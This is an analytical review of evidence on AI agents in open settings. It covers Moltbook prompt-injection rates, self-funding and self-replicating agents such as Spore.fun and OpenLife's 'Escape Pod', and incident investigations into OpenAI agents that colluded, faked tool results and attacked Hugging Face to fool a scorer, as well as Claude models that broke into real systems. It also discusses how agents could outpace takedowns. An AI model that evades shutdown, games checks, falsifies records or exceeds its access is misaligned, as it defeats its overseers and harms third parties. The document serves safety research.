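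Li's main check uses the site's shutdown. In the first six hours after the site reopened, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, which Li explains by people coming back first to log their agents in. But Li also says that accounts with regular timing increased over the next few days because they needed no manual login and resumed before people did, which contradicts the first explanation.

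Li also traced six themes that made headlines, including machine consciousness, the lobster religion and hostility to humans. None began with a clearly autonomous account, and all became less common after the shutdown. Li treats the decline as evidence that people had been promoting the themes, but a decline doesn't show that. Agents' talk of "my human", which Li attributes to the site's own instructions, fell by a factor of 3.9, more than talk of consciousness or the religion.

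Tracing individual posts gives better evidence of their origin than Li's timing method does. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent 'social network'* reports that people staged the viral post in which an agent seemed to call for a secret language, a theme whose origin the timing method had left unresolved. Li also cites an investigation that found that several famous screenshots came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that never existed.

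Counting owners is difficult too. Wiz found 88 agents per account, while *Form Without Function* found that only eight of 106,916 linked X accounts ran more than one agent. The two figures cover different groups of agents, so they don't necessarily conflict. One person may also have created many of the X accounts, since 71% had neither a profile picture nor a biography. Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination, such as numbered names or identical posts, in 13.7% of agents.

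### Safety claims that survive

Even if we knew for certain who wrote each post, we wouldn't know what the agents did. An agent can promise in a reply to run a command and never run it, or obey a hidden instruction without mentioning it. Nothing on Moltbook would have shown that Ash's report was false.

The underlying models are mostly unknown as well. *Form Without Function* reports that only 1.5% of agents name their model, and 89% of those name Claude. Researchers therefore can't compare models, or separate a population effect from a change in the models that operators use. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) concludes that the agents' motives are also unclear, because outsiders can't see the incentives and prompts behind the posts.

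Operators also choose whether to join, and many lose interest quickly. Of the agents with at least five actions in *Form Without Function*, 92.7% had gone silent at least two days before the study ended. A bank couldn't infer much about its customer-service agent from the failure rate of this group. The agents also react to one another, so, as in the simulated towns, they aren't independent observations.

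The best-supported conclusion is that an agent reading an open network will encounter attacks. Gautam and colleagues flagged 0.35% of posts, from 1,746 accounts, as attempts at prompt injection. An agent that reads ten random posts at each of 48 daily wake-ups would encounter about 1.7 flagged posts a day. Some of these may only discuss attacks, since the search used fixed text patterns. It matters little here whether agents or people wrote the posts, because a real attack is equally dangerous either way. We don't know how often the attacks work.

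Other agents also provide little protection against harmful content. In *Form Without Function*, the ten accounts that produced the most harmful content received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. Some of those votes may be fake, which would make votes an even worse safeguard. One person with a script may also control many accounts that repeat the same claim, so repetition gives an agent little reason to trust it.

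Another risk is that whoever controls Moltbook's instruction file can try to redirect all the agents at once. *Form Without Function* treats six changes to the site's instruction files as natural experiments and concludes that firm rules work while gentle advice doesn't. Some of these comparisons are weaker evidence of the risk than the system's design is. Daily cryptocurrency posts in the main community fell by 83% after a new rule banned them there, but their share of posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, which implies that all posting there dropped by about 80%. The period before the ban also included the huge token surge of February 9. Another rule limited new agents to three posts on their first day, yet they still averaged 3.57.

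This evidence supports the weak claim that closed tests need supplementing, since a test designer might leave out things like the bot farm and the rigged votes. It doesn't support the strong claim, because developers can now add both to a closed test. There is much less evidence that agents spontaneously founded a religion or turned against humanity, or that they police each other effectively.

### Data that would settle the rest

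Operators could resolve much of the uncertainty about authorship by sharing their agents' logs. A harness can record whether a timer or a person's message started each turn, which model ran and which tools it used. Logs from a few hundred volunteers would be enough to estimate how often Li's method misclassifies agents like theirs, though spammers would be unlikely to volunteer.

Researchers could measure how often hidden instructions work by posting harmless ones and counting the agents that obey. Zhang and colleagues describe an attempt at this on Moltbook, a post with a hidden request for agents to reply with "PINEAPPLE" and their username. Visible replies would give only a minimum count, because some agents might try to comply but fail to post.

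Adding upvotes at random would better test whether agents respond to social rewards. *Form Without Function* cites an experiment on a human site in which one added upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely. On Moltbook, researchers could upvote randomly chosen posts and check whether the agents that wrote them then posted more than other agents. They would still need the operators' logs to tell whether the agent or its owner had responded.

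Meta is in the best position to study the instruction file. It could send a new version to a random half of the agents and compare them with the rest, so that surges and other changes on the same day wouldn't distort the comparison. Its server records might also show which accounts share an owner, which would let it give all of an owner's agents the same version.

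## Case studies of agents that pay for their own computing

Moltbook agents run on computers and model subscriptions that their owners pay for and can cancel. A few projects have tried to remove this dependence by giving agents their own money to rent machines. An agent that could reliably pay for its own computing might keep running after its operator lost interest or wanted it to stop, so it matters how independent these agents have become.

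### Rented machines, sealed hardware and wallets

An agent needs a computer for its harness and access to a language model, and it can now buy both with cryptocurrency. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a work of speculative design, describes computing that anyone, including a program, can buy without an account. Some of it comes from networks of data centres and hobbyists who lease out spare machines. The host sees a payment and a running server but may not know whose agent is using it. The host can switch the server off, but an agent with money can rent another elsewhere.

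Programs can make very small payments with x402, a protocol for buying a single web request with a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency whose value follows the dollar. In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted 11.64 million x402 payments in 30 days on one blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain together). The payments totaled about $639,000, an average of 5.5 cents each, which is less than the fixed fee of about 30 cents that card networks often charge. The count includes any program that pays this way, so it doesn't show how many of the buyers were language-model agents.

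A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner can't read or alter. It can also certify which program is running inside it (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*). Strangers can therefore verify an agent's code, while even its operator may be unable to read its memory. The agent can also create its own secret keys there, which not even the person who deployed it can extract, according to *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026). The machine's owner can still turn the machine off, but stopping the agent remotely requires an off switch that its developers built in beforehand.

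Whoever holds those keys can spend the money in the agent's wallet, and no bank checks whether they are entitled to. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that an OpenAI research model paid fees on a test network from a wallet it had no permission to use. Every payment is public, so investigators can trace it, but the wallet has no name attached. Allen and colleagues add that nobody can reverse a fraudulent payment. Stablecoins are a partial exception, because the company that issues them can freeze them.

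A public register called ERC-8004 is meant to give agents lasting identities and reputations. Jin and colleagues found 386,665 identities in it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) flagged between 59% and 91% of the reviewers on three blockchains as fake, so a good reputation there is weak evidence about an agent and even weaker evidence about who is behind it.

### The life and death of Spore.fun's agents

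Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, which supplies sealed computing, launched Spore.fun on December 25, 2024. Their founding rule was that only an AI may create another AI. Each agent follows the same life cycle:

1. It issues a memecoin, a cryptocurrency that people buy mainly to speculate, and promotes it from its own account on X.
2. It rents sealed computing from Phala with the proceeds.
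3. If its coin reaches a valuation of $500,000, it copies its settings with random changes, for example to how often it posts, and launches offspring with their own wallets and coins.
4. If it misses that target within a set period, such as 14 days, it destroys itself and its remaining money goes into a common fund.

The valuation is the latest price multiplied by the number of coins that will ever exist, so it can reach $500,000 even if buyers have spent far less.

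The original agent had two offspring, Adam and Eve. The next three generations had six, four and one members. The average offspring per agent rose from two to three, then fell to 0.67, 0.25 and zero. By May 18, 2025, all 13 descendants were gone. The original was still running, with a coin valued at $1.1 million and about $114,000 in its wallet.

Hu and Rong studied 17,214 posts that the original agent published between January and April 2025, 95% of which were replies. They also used blockchain records and two one-hour interviews with core developers. Their evidence is therefore richest for the original agent, the only one that survived. They concede that the short run did not show open-ended evolution.

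**Snipers.** Some traders, known as snipers, watched the public wallets that paid for new launches. The moment a new coin appeared, they bought up its first supply, which left little for ordinary buyers. Hu and Rong write that this wiped out Generation 1. (They must be numbering the generations differently here, because the original agent is the first generation in the family tree.)

The developers responded with a patch that spread the money over seven candidate coins and kept the one that snipers had targeted least. Legitimate buyers lost out and complained. A later patch launched candidates in random phases, dropped any with suspicious early trading, and published a coin's address only once demand looked genuine. This back-and-forth between the developers and the snipers lasted less than three months.

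A closed test could have included the first attack, since a 2023 study cited by Hu and Rong had already examined sniper bots on other blockchains. Honest buyers' reactions to the first defence would have been harder to simulate because nobody had tried that defence on them before, and this kind of feedback makes deployment hard to imitate.

Spore.fun is a much weaker case of evolution. Programmers wrote the defences, and Hu and Rong don't trace any agent's success to an inherited mutation. Speculators put large sums into Adam's and Eve's coins almost as soon as they appeared, before the agents had done much to justify the investment. If hype decided which agents reproduced, the agents' traits had little effect on how many offspring they had, so selection on those traits was weak.

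The agents stored every reply and mention they received on X, and these memories shaped what they wrote next. Trolls repeated an insult until an agent began to repeat it too. The sealed hardware hadn't failed. It keeps the machine's owner from tampering with the memory, but it doesn't stop the agent from saving what trolls write to it.

Two agents, Adam and Eve, started with identical code and ran on the same language model. When a developer proposed adding "community DNA", features suggested by people, to their offspring, Adam posted that it wanted "no human-interaction features" in its line. Eve welcomed the idea. Tong then wrote separate rules for the two families. Adam's family would launch coins with no protection against snipers and accept that most would fail. Eve's would take proposals from people, cap what any one person could contribute, and set aside fixed shares of the money for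 running costs.

Hu and Rong attribute the split to two weeks of different experiences. That is plausible, but language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same agent might have given either answer on different days. One way to check would have been to ask each agent the question fifty times, then swap their memories and ask again. Public posts are also an uncertain guide to what drives an agent. In *Conversable Complexity*, Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026) value agent populations because their exchanges are readable, but warn that agents' accounts of themselves can be deceptive or incomplete.

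Whatever caused the split, it shows a limit of verified code. The certificates for Adam's and Eve's programs would have matched, so an inspector who saw only the certificates would have had no reason to expect the two agents to behave differently.

### OpenLife's allowance

OpenLife grew out of an earlier attempt at self-supporting software. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami, 2024) describes small programs that sold pictures to pay for mutated copies of themselves. In a 2022 trial on a test network, the population grew to 225 programs. The programs could not act unprompted, so they offered to pay outsiders to trigger them.

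OpenLife ran six language-model agents from late March to mid-June 2026, the first twelve weeks of a continuing deployment. The agents used the OpenClaw harness, whose heartbeats prompt the model at regular intervals. Two ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, two on Gemini 3.1 Pro, one on GPT-5.4 and one on a small local model. Agents paid for each model call from a starting balance of $600, and an agent that ran out of money counted as dead.

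At first the agents did little except respond to messages. In late April, the researchers deleted an OpenClaw instruction to have no independent goals and not to pursue self-preservation, replication or power, and instead told the agents that they were artificial life in the real world. The share of chat messages that agents sent spontaneously then rose steeply.

Masumori and colleagues counted a message as spontaneous if nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes, so a slow reply could count as spontaneous. They also changed other things during the run and acknowledge that they can't separate emergent behaviour from the effects of the new instructions. The restriction on self-preservation was only a few lines of text in the harness, which the people running the agents could delete.

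No agent earned enough to support itself before its balance ran out. Early on, OpenLife woke the agents every five minutes, and one agent spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep, until the researchers lengthened the interval. On May 9, just as the agents would have started dying for lack of money, the researchers began paying an allowance of $15 a day, which removed that threat.

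The first outside income came on day 85, when a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays by an agent called sami. That would cover eight hours of the allowance. The agents also produced music, games and websites, but found their work much harder to sell than to make.

The agents became somewhat more cautious after dealing with strangers. One of them, liv, received an access key in an unsolicited email and used it to run a command before checking who had sent it. The agents later began to record how much they trusted each contact. They also built a scheme called Escape Pod, which lets an encrypted copy of an agent move elsewhere only after the group agrees that the agent's host has stopped running. A host also stops running when its operator deliberately switches it off, so a scheme like this could undo a shutdown.

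Masumori and colleagues report no attempts to bypass containment, but note that this does not guarantee safety, because the trial was so closely supervised.

### Stages of self-sovereignty

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set out what full independence would require. They define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that obtains the resources to keep itself running and acts online without continuing human participation. It must be able to:

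- carry out tasks without real-time oversight;
- acquire and spend enough resources to do without a sponsor;
- move or copy itself, so that no single party can easily shut it down;
- change its behaviour or tools when conditions change.

They arrange these abilities in four levels.

| Level | What the agent can do | How people can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carries out long tasks with a sponsor's money and accounts | End the process or revoke its credentials |
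| 2. Self-funding | Earns at least its running costs and buys its own services | Shut down the machine or account it depends on |
| 3. Replicating | Sets up copies elsewhere and transfers its memory and keys | Remove copies faster than new ones appear |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also revises its own code and tactics to get around obstacles | No single organisation can |

OpenLife's agents are at level 1, although they can also rewrite their own instruction files, which is a higher-level ability. Spore.fun's original agent comes closer to level 2. It had money and rented its own computing, but its income came from speculation in its coin rather than from selling anything useful. Qu and colleagues consider agents like this fragile because a single change in a platform's rules could end their only source of income.

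An agent reaches level 2 when its expected revenue R covers its costs:

E[R] ≥ C(model) + C(tools) + C(servers) + C(transactions) + C(retries).

The cost of failed attempts is easy to overlook. If an agent completes half its jobs, each successful job has to cover roughly the cost of two attempts.

Qu and colleagues call self-sovereign agents a near-term possibility because the parts already exist, but they find little evidence that agents can support themselves for long. They cite a top success rate of 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance projects by comparing their work with a professional's. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) has since reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. An agent with that success rate could plausibly earn enough to cover its computing costs, if it can find clients.

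For agents that pay for their own computing, finding clients may now be the harder part. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent had 24 hours to expand a working iPhone app business, with $350, a computer and unlimited use of the model. It gained five users and no new revenue, and its balance fell to $250.50 even though it didn't have to pay for the model. According to the company's headline, the agent also lied and sent spam. This was a single run, and one day is too short to judge a business.

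Level 2 may still be possible for narrow work. Qu and colleagues mention one model that costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 a week. They also cite a LinkedIn post about an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. If both figures are right, such an agent could just about cover its model costs for as long as the publishing platform allowed it. At a dollar an hour, Spore.fun's original agent could run for about 13 years on its savings if they kept their value.

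Researchers can test how well agents spend money without making them earn it. In the *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), twelve configurations of model and settings each attempted 80 payment tasks with real stablecoins. The agents had to compare quotes, stay within a budget and report their expenses, and in 26 of the tasks the main challenge was an adversarial transaction. But the sellers were simulated and shared one wallet, so this was still a closed test.

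### Copies that outnumber deaths

At level 3, an agent has to copy itself faster than people can remove the copies:

λ(spawn) > λ(takedown).

The best example so far of an agent that pays for its own computing doesn't use a language model. For *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026) built a program that shares freely licensed videos. Each copy rents a server and holds Bitcoin. Every twelve hours, it checks whether to extend its lease or pay for another copy. A copy that is about to run out of money sends what is left to the richest copy it can find.

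The program was ready for real markets, but the experiments ran on replicas of the Bitcoin network and of a marketplace that sells servers for Bitcoin. Starting with €10,000 and no income, the fleet grew to 33 servers before the money ran out on day 153. With simulated income, it had 268 births and 190 deaths over 510 days.

Births outnumbered deaths by 1.4 to one in that run, but this would not make a new line safe from extinction. In a simple model where copies appear and disappear independently at constant rates, a line that starts with one agent dies out with probability

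λ(takedown) / λ(spawn) = 1/1.4 ≈ 71%.

A line that starts with ten agents dies out only about 3% of the time, so an early shutdown is far more useful than a late one. But real copies aren't independent. Spore.fun's agents all relied on Phala, X and the same coin-launching site, so a ban by any one of them could have affected every generation at once.

In the simulation, copies inherited a level of caution, which set how much money they kept in reserve after reproducing. Cautious lineages did no better when income paused, contrary to what Dogariu and Pouwelse expected, and less cautious ones reproduced faster in good times, so selection favoured low caution. The simulation can't show whether anyone would pay for the videos, because the researchers supplied the income.

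### Who decided what survived

*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* cites Spore.fun as a system of agents with "no human able to reach in and stop them". But in the case study it cites, Hu and Rong report that the developers could end any agent at will with a kill switch, and that later generations would not have survived without the developers' patches.

The agents also depended on X. It allowed each account 2,400 posts a day and required a verified phone number from accounts that used its developer tools. In April 2025, it introduced a policy that let it suspend bots it considered manipulative. An agent with savings could keep running without its X account, but it would lose the audience that bought its coin.

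The other projects have similar dependencies. OpenLife's researchers created the agents' accounts, repaired failures and paid the bills. The video-sharing servers check a code repository every minute and install whatever it contains, so whoever controls the repository can rewrite or stop the whole fleet. Bankless describes Conway's Automaton, an open-source agent template from early 2026 whose loop stops when its wallet is empty. It is designed to buy servers from Conway Cloud without human approval, so whoever runs that service could also cut it off.

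Some of these controls exist only because developers chose to keep them. Developers could leave out a kill switch without any new technology, and Dogariu and Pouwelse say a voting system is in development for deciding which code changes their servers accept.

Outside barriers, such as identity checks, are harder to remove but have gaps. Allen and colleagues write that current models still can't copy themselves onto outside infrastructure from start to finish, partly because they struggle with these checks. But the checks protect only the providers that use them, and the marketplace that Dogariu and Pouwelse copied sells servers entirely through software and Bitcoin payments. Newer models may also get past checks that stopped older ones.

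Running out of money doesn't reliably shut an agent down either. Hu and Fangting argue that an agent on a blockchain can go bankrupt but never stops permanently, because anyone can revive it later by topping up its wallet. This holds only if its memory and keys survive somewhere. When the lease on one of the video servers expires, any Bitcoin still on it is lost for good.

The agents in these cases still depended on people, but the cases don't show that people could have stopped an agent built to resist them. The developers of Spore.fun and OpenLife wanted their agents to survive, and most of their interventions kept agents running.

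## Developers' usage data and incident investigations

A company that runs a model can see far more of what agents do than any outsider. Its records include the tools agents call and often the reasoning a model writes before it acts, neither of which the researchers studying Moltbook could see. Developers publish only a little of this, mostly as statistics on ordinary use or incident reports.

### How people supervise their agents

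Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two sets of records. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command) by agents that customers built on Claude. It covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic can't reliably link one call to the next. The second set contains about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Anthropic can follow these from start to finish. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the records, so Claude classified them.

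Most of the sampled agents seemed to work under some restraint, which fits what Reid and colleagues heard from companies. Claude judged that 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions, and that 73% had a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of calls did something irreversible, such as emailing a customer. People were less often involved in complex tasks (67% of calls) than in very simple ones (87%). The figures for human involvement are probably too high, because Claude sometimes saw a person where there was none.

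The 0.8% is less reassuring than it sounds because it is a share of actions rather than jobs. If every job took 100 tool calls and each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about 55% of jobs would include at least one irreversible action. The true share is probably lower, since irreversible actions are likely to cluster in a few kinds of agent, but Anthropic can't calculate it without linking calls from the same job.

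In the Claude Code sessions, supervision varied with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with 750. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving every step to watching and intervening when something looks wrong. But people who reach 750 sessions are unusual, and the difference may arise because those who trusted the agent least gave up early. Following the same people over time would help separate the two explanations. A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two each, which is too few to follow a typical user over time.

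Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks better models were not the only cause. Claude stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though this doesn't show whether it stopped at the right moments.

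These figures describe how much freedom people give agents and how risky another copy of Claude rates the work, not how often agents fail. Anthropic also can't separate real use from testing, and it suspects that many of the actions rated riskiest came from security evaluations. To protect privacy, it leaves out activities that too few customers engage in, which could easily include the strangest and most dangerous uses.

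### A sealed test that leaked

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks an agent to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents discovered a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files within five days, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

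OpenAI thought its test was closed, but the agents could reach the live internet, so their environment was open. Their population was open in one respect, because agents joined and left without anyone choosing them, although a single company had made and launched them all.

The incident doesn't fit the strong claim well, because a test revealed the failure, though only by accident. But tests of one agent at a time would have missed it. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and they got further by dividing the work among hundreds of agents. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. A developer could now study this behavior deliberately in a sealed environment, provided someone checks that it is properly sealed.

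Contact with the group seems to have strongly influenced whether agents joined the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part, although agents recognised that it was outside their task. A search for agents that tried to warn a human found none, though between three and six briefly considered it. The 533 agents had already chosen to stay on the board, so they may have been more likely to join anyway. To measure the effect of contact properly, researchers would have to show the board to randomly chosen agents and compare them with agents that had the same tasks but didn't see it.

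### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates dangerous capabilities in AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether the benchmark had contributed. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked.

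The investigators began with about 80 transcripts and soon received about 200 more, all of which OpenAI had selected. To find out how much was missing, they drew messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. Of 15 messages about the attack, they could trace only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the activity.

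It then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators already had some of them. This time they attributed 99 of 100 random messages to agents in their collection. With a sample that small, the true share could be as low as about 95%, but that is still far above the earlier 30%. The findings also changed, because the investigators could see from the fuller collection that agents had falsified parts of their own records.

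At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contain tool results that an agent had deliberately faked, whereas Ash's false report about the deleted email may have been an honest mistake. The investigators found small, obvious trials and might have missed more skilful forgeries. Most transcripts also lack some activity. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, after agents had gained administrator rights over machines that hosted it, so the investigators couldn't rule out that its contents had been changed before the copy was made.

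The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. Wijk and colleagues report that these AI analysts made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. One described a plainly malicious act without making clear that it was malicious. The investigators saw no sign that the analysts were deliberately deceiving them, but weren't confident that they would have noticed. Having a different company's model reread a sample would have been a useful check.

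### What the transcripts explained

The transcripts suggest that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Early accounts, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, reported that they did it to steal the benchmark's solutions. Many agents had already concluded that their tasks were impossible, and they believed that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject a correct answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed with an answer they had worked out within hours of starting to collaborate.

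Better protection for the answer key would therefore have left the main motive in place. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* makes the general argument with the example of a model that deletes the code that monitors it. A filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them may be enough if the model was merely confused, but a model that was trying to escape oversight will look for a way around the filter.

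The investigators still couldn't test their explanations by experiment. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had deactivated before the investigators arrived, so they couldn't rerun it with only solvable tasks to see whether the cheating stopped. They had extensive evidence of what the agents did and the reasons they gave, but much less evidence of why this model reasoned that way.

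### Another group, on a public wiki

In May 2026, a second group of OpenAI agents doing timed web research began sharing answers on a public, almost abandoned German programming wiki. They made about 17,000 edits under more than 3,700 self-chosen names, so the number of agents is uncertain.

*The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) compares the two incidents with research on how people communicate in disasters. People who lose their usual channels gather on whatever channel remains and organise themselves there, and Simon argues that the agents formed social networks in much the same way. More usefully, Simon separates how well a group coordinates from whether its beliefs are true and whether it stays within its authority. In the Hugging Face incident, hundreds of agents coordinated for days to fool an inspection that didn't exist. Some signed their messages cryptographically to prove who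 had sent them, which made impersonation harder but didn't correct the shared mistake.

Simon worked from published accounts and doesn't treat the incidents as independent, because the agents shared a developer. Similar training could explain why both groups behaved alike, even if agents have no general tendency to form societies.

Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, tried to measure coordination on the wiki. The test counts pairs of edits that different agents made to the same page at about the same time, then shuffles the agents' names many times to see what count chance would produce. The first attempt gave p = 0.0005, apparently strong evidence of coordination. But the program had already discarded every pair in which both edits came from the same agent, so all 2,286,667 remaining pairs came from different agents and no shuffle could exceed the real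 count. When Murtuza corrected the error, the result reversed. Edits close together in time came from the same agent more often than chance would predict.

This doesn't mean the agents worked alone. An agent that edits its own post three times in a minute adds several same-agent pairs, but an agent that only reads another's answer adds none. The text of the edits is better evidence of whether agents passed on information. Of 13,692 edits, 4,320 (32%) used the agents' own vocabulary for doing so, such as "relay" and "confirmed". An earlier search for ordinary words like "message" and "reply" had found only 33 edits.

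Murtuza also found that activity on a page fell sharply after the wiki's volunteer moderator deleted material. However, the moderator probably deleted material when a page was busy, and activity would then tend to fall anyway.

### Four incidents out of how many?

We know about these incidents because they were serious and somebody noticed. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 collected 44 others in which agents at major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR (2026) rates such cases by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its limits and what it did to avoid detection. We can use these ratings to compare the cases but not to estimate how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many similar runs went well or how many failures went unseen.

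Anthropic's search of its own records comes closer to providing a rate. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, the first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts that staff believed involved internet access, but it missed a batch. A wider scan found a fourth incident, from January. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that this scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review.

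Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is one in 120 million, and three in 141,000 is one in 47,000, but neither is a sound failure rate. Most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to attack a real system, and the smaller set was incomplete. The incident count is also ambiguous, because one incident spanned four separate runs. Calculating a useful rate would require knowing in how many runs a model could have reached a real target.

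Containment also failed in these tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error connected them to the real internet. The Next Web reports that Claude Mythos 5 kept reasoning that it was in a simulation despite clear evidence to the contrary. The model mistook reality for a test and did real damage, which is the reverse of the usual worry about evaluation awareness. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes the incidents partly to the company's operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions.

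### Who gets to investigate

METR wants companies to log incidents routinely and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. The Decoder reports that METR would give those researchers complete transcripts, interviews with staff, access to the models involved and a way to search the training data for similar behaviour. For the most thorough investigations, METR would also have developers retrain models without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears. In the Hugging Face case, outsiders had the interviews and most of the transcripts, but not the main model or its training data.

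Critics of OpenAI's terms objected to the short period and the narrow list of questions, because agents had used similar message boards since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after July 13, the last day the investigation covered. Some argued that the report wasn't independent because OpenAI could redact it and decide whether to invite the investigators back. They wanted an investigation more like those into air crashes, which don't depend on the airline's goodwill.

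The redactions seem to have done limited harm to the investigation. OpenAI allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning and removed some quantities and details about how it had trained the main model. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from redactions they describe in the report, nothing important to their conclusions is missing. OpenAI also invited them back twice when their data proved inadequate. The investigators' dependence on companies' goodwill is a more serious concern. They acknowledge that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions.

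Terms for outside reviewers vary widely, even with the same developer. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) saw only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing. Evaluators had much more access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. METR could still disclose the redactions and say which findings depended on the missing material, so readers know which conclusions they have to take on trust.

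Anthropic has signed an agreement that gives METR an initial eight weeks to investigate the company's four security incidents and lets employees share confidential information. METR can also read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which would let it look for the wider pattern that OpenAI's terms excluded.

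## How to measure safety when conditions keep changing

Researchers can't calculate a failure rate just from a list of incidents, such as the four that Anthropic found. To get a usable rate, they have to decide before they start what they are studying, how much use they will observe, and which events they will count as failures.

### The unit, the exposure and the failure

The unit of a study can be a model, an agent, a group of agents or a whole deployed system.

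| Unit | Example of a question | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Does the new model refuse fraud more often than the old one? | prompts |
| Agent | How often does this shopkeeper sell below cost? | orders |
| Group | Does a false claim spread among 50 agents? | group-weeks |
| Whole system | Do customers lose more money after the release? | all purchases, with or without an agent |

Akkil and colleagues argue that safety analysis should treat the whole system as its unit, including the agents' surroundings and the feedback between them. This suits studying how failures spread, but it yields less data per simulation, because a simulated town of ten agents counts as only one observation. A company choosing between two models can still learn a lot from smaller units, as long as it doesn't present the result as a finding about the whole system.

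Exposure is the amount of use over which researchers count failures, and how they measure it can change which agent looks safer. Suppose agent A takes 20 actions per job and leaks private data once in 1,000 jobs, while agent B takes 200 actions per job and leaks once in 500 jobs. B leaks twice as often per job, but it looks five times as safe per action because it leaks once in 100,000 actions and A leaks once in 20,000. The per-job comparison is the relevant one for a customer who hands over whole jobs.

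The definition of failure matters just as much. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a measured harm rate depends on the model, how testers provoke it, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling method. A stricter grader raises the rate even if the model stays the same. Trials with human supervisors also need a rule for cases where a person stops the agent in time. Counting these attempts as failures keeps good supervision from making the agent look safer than it is.

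### What a clean record can promise

If each episode fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing n episodes without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on an agent's failure rate is about 0.1%. An agent that handles a million episodes a day could still fail 1,000 times a day, or it might never fail, since the test rules out only higher rates. To rule out an average of more than one failure a day, the developer would need three million clean trials. A single failure in n trials raises the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. If the developer then fixes the agent, the count has to start again, because the earlier trials tested a different agent.

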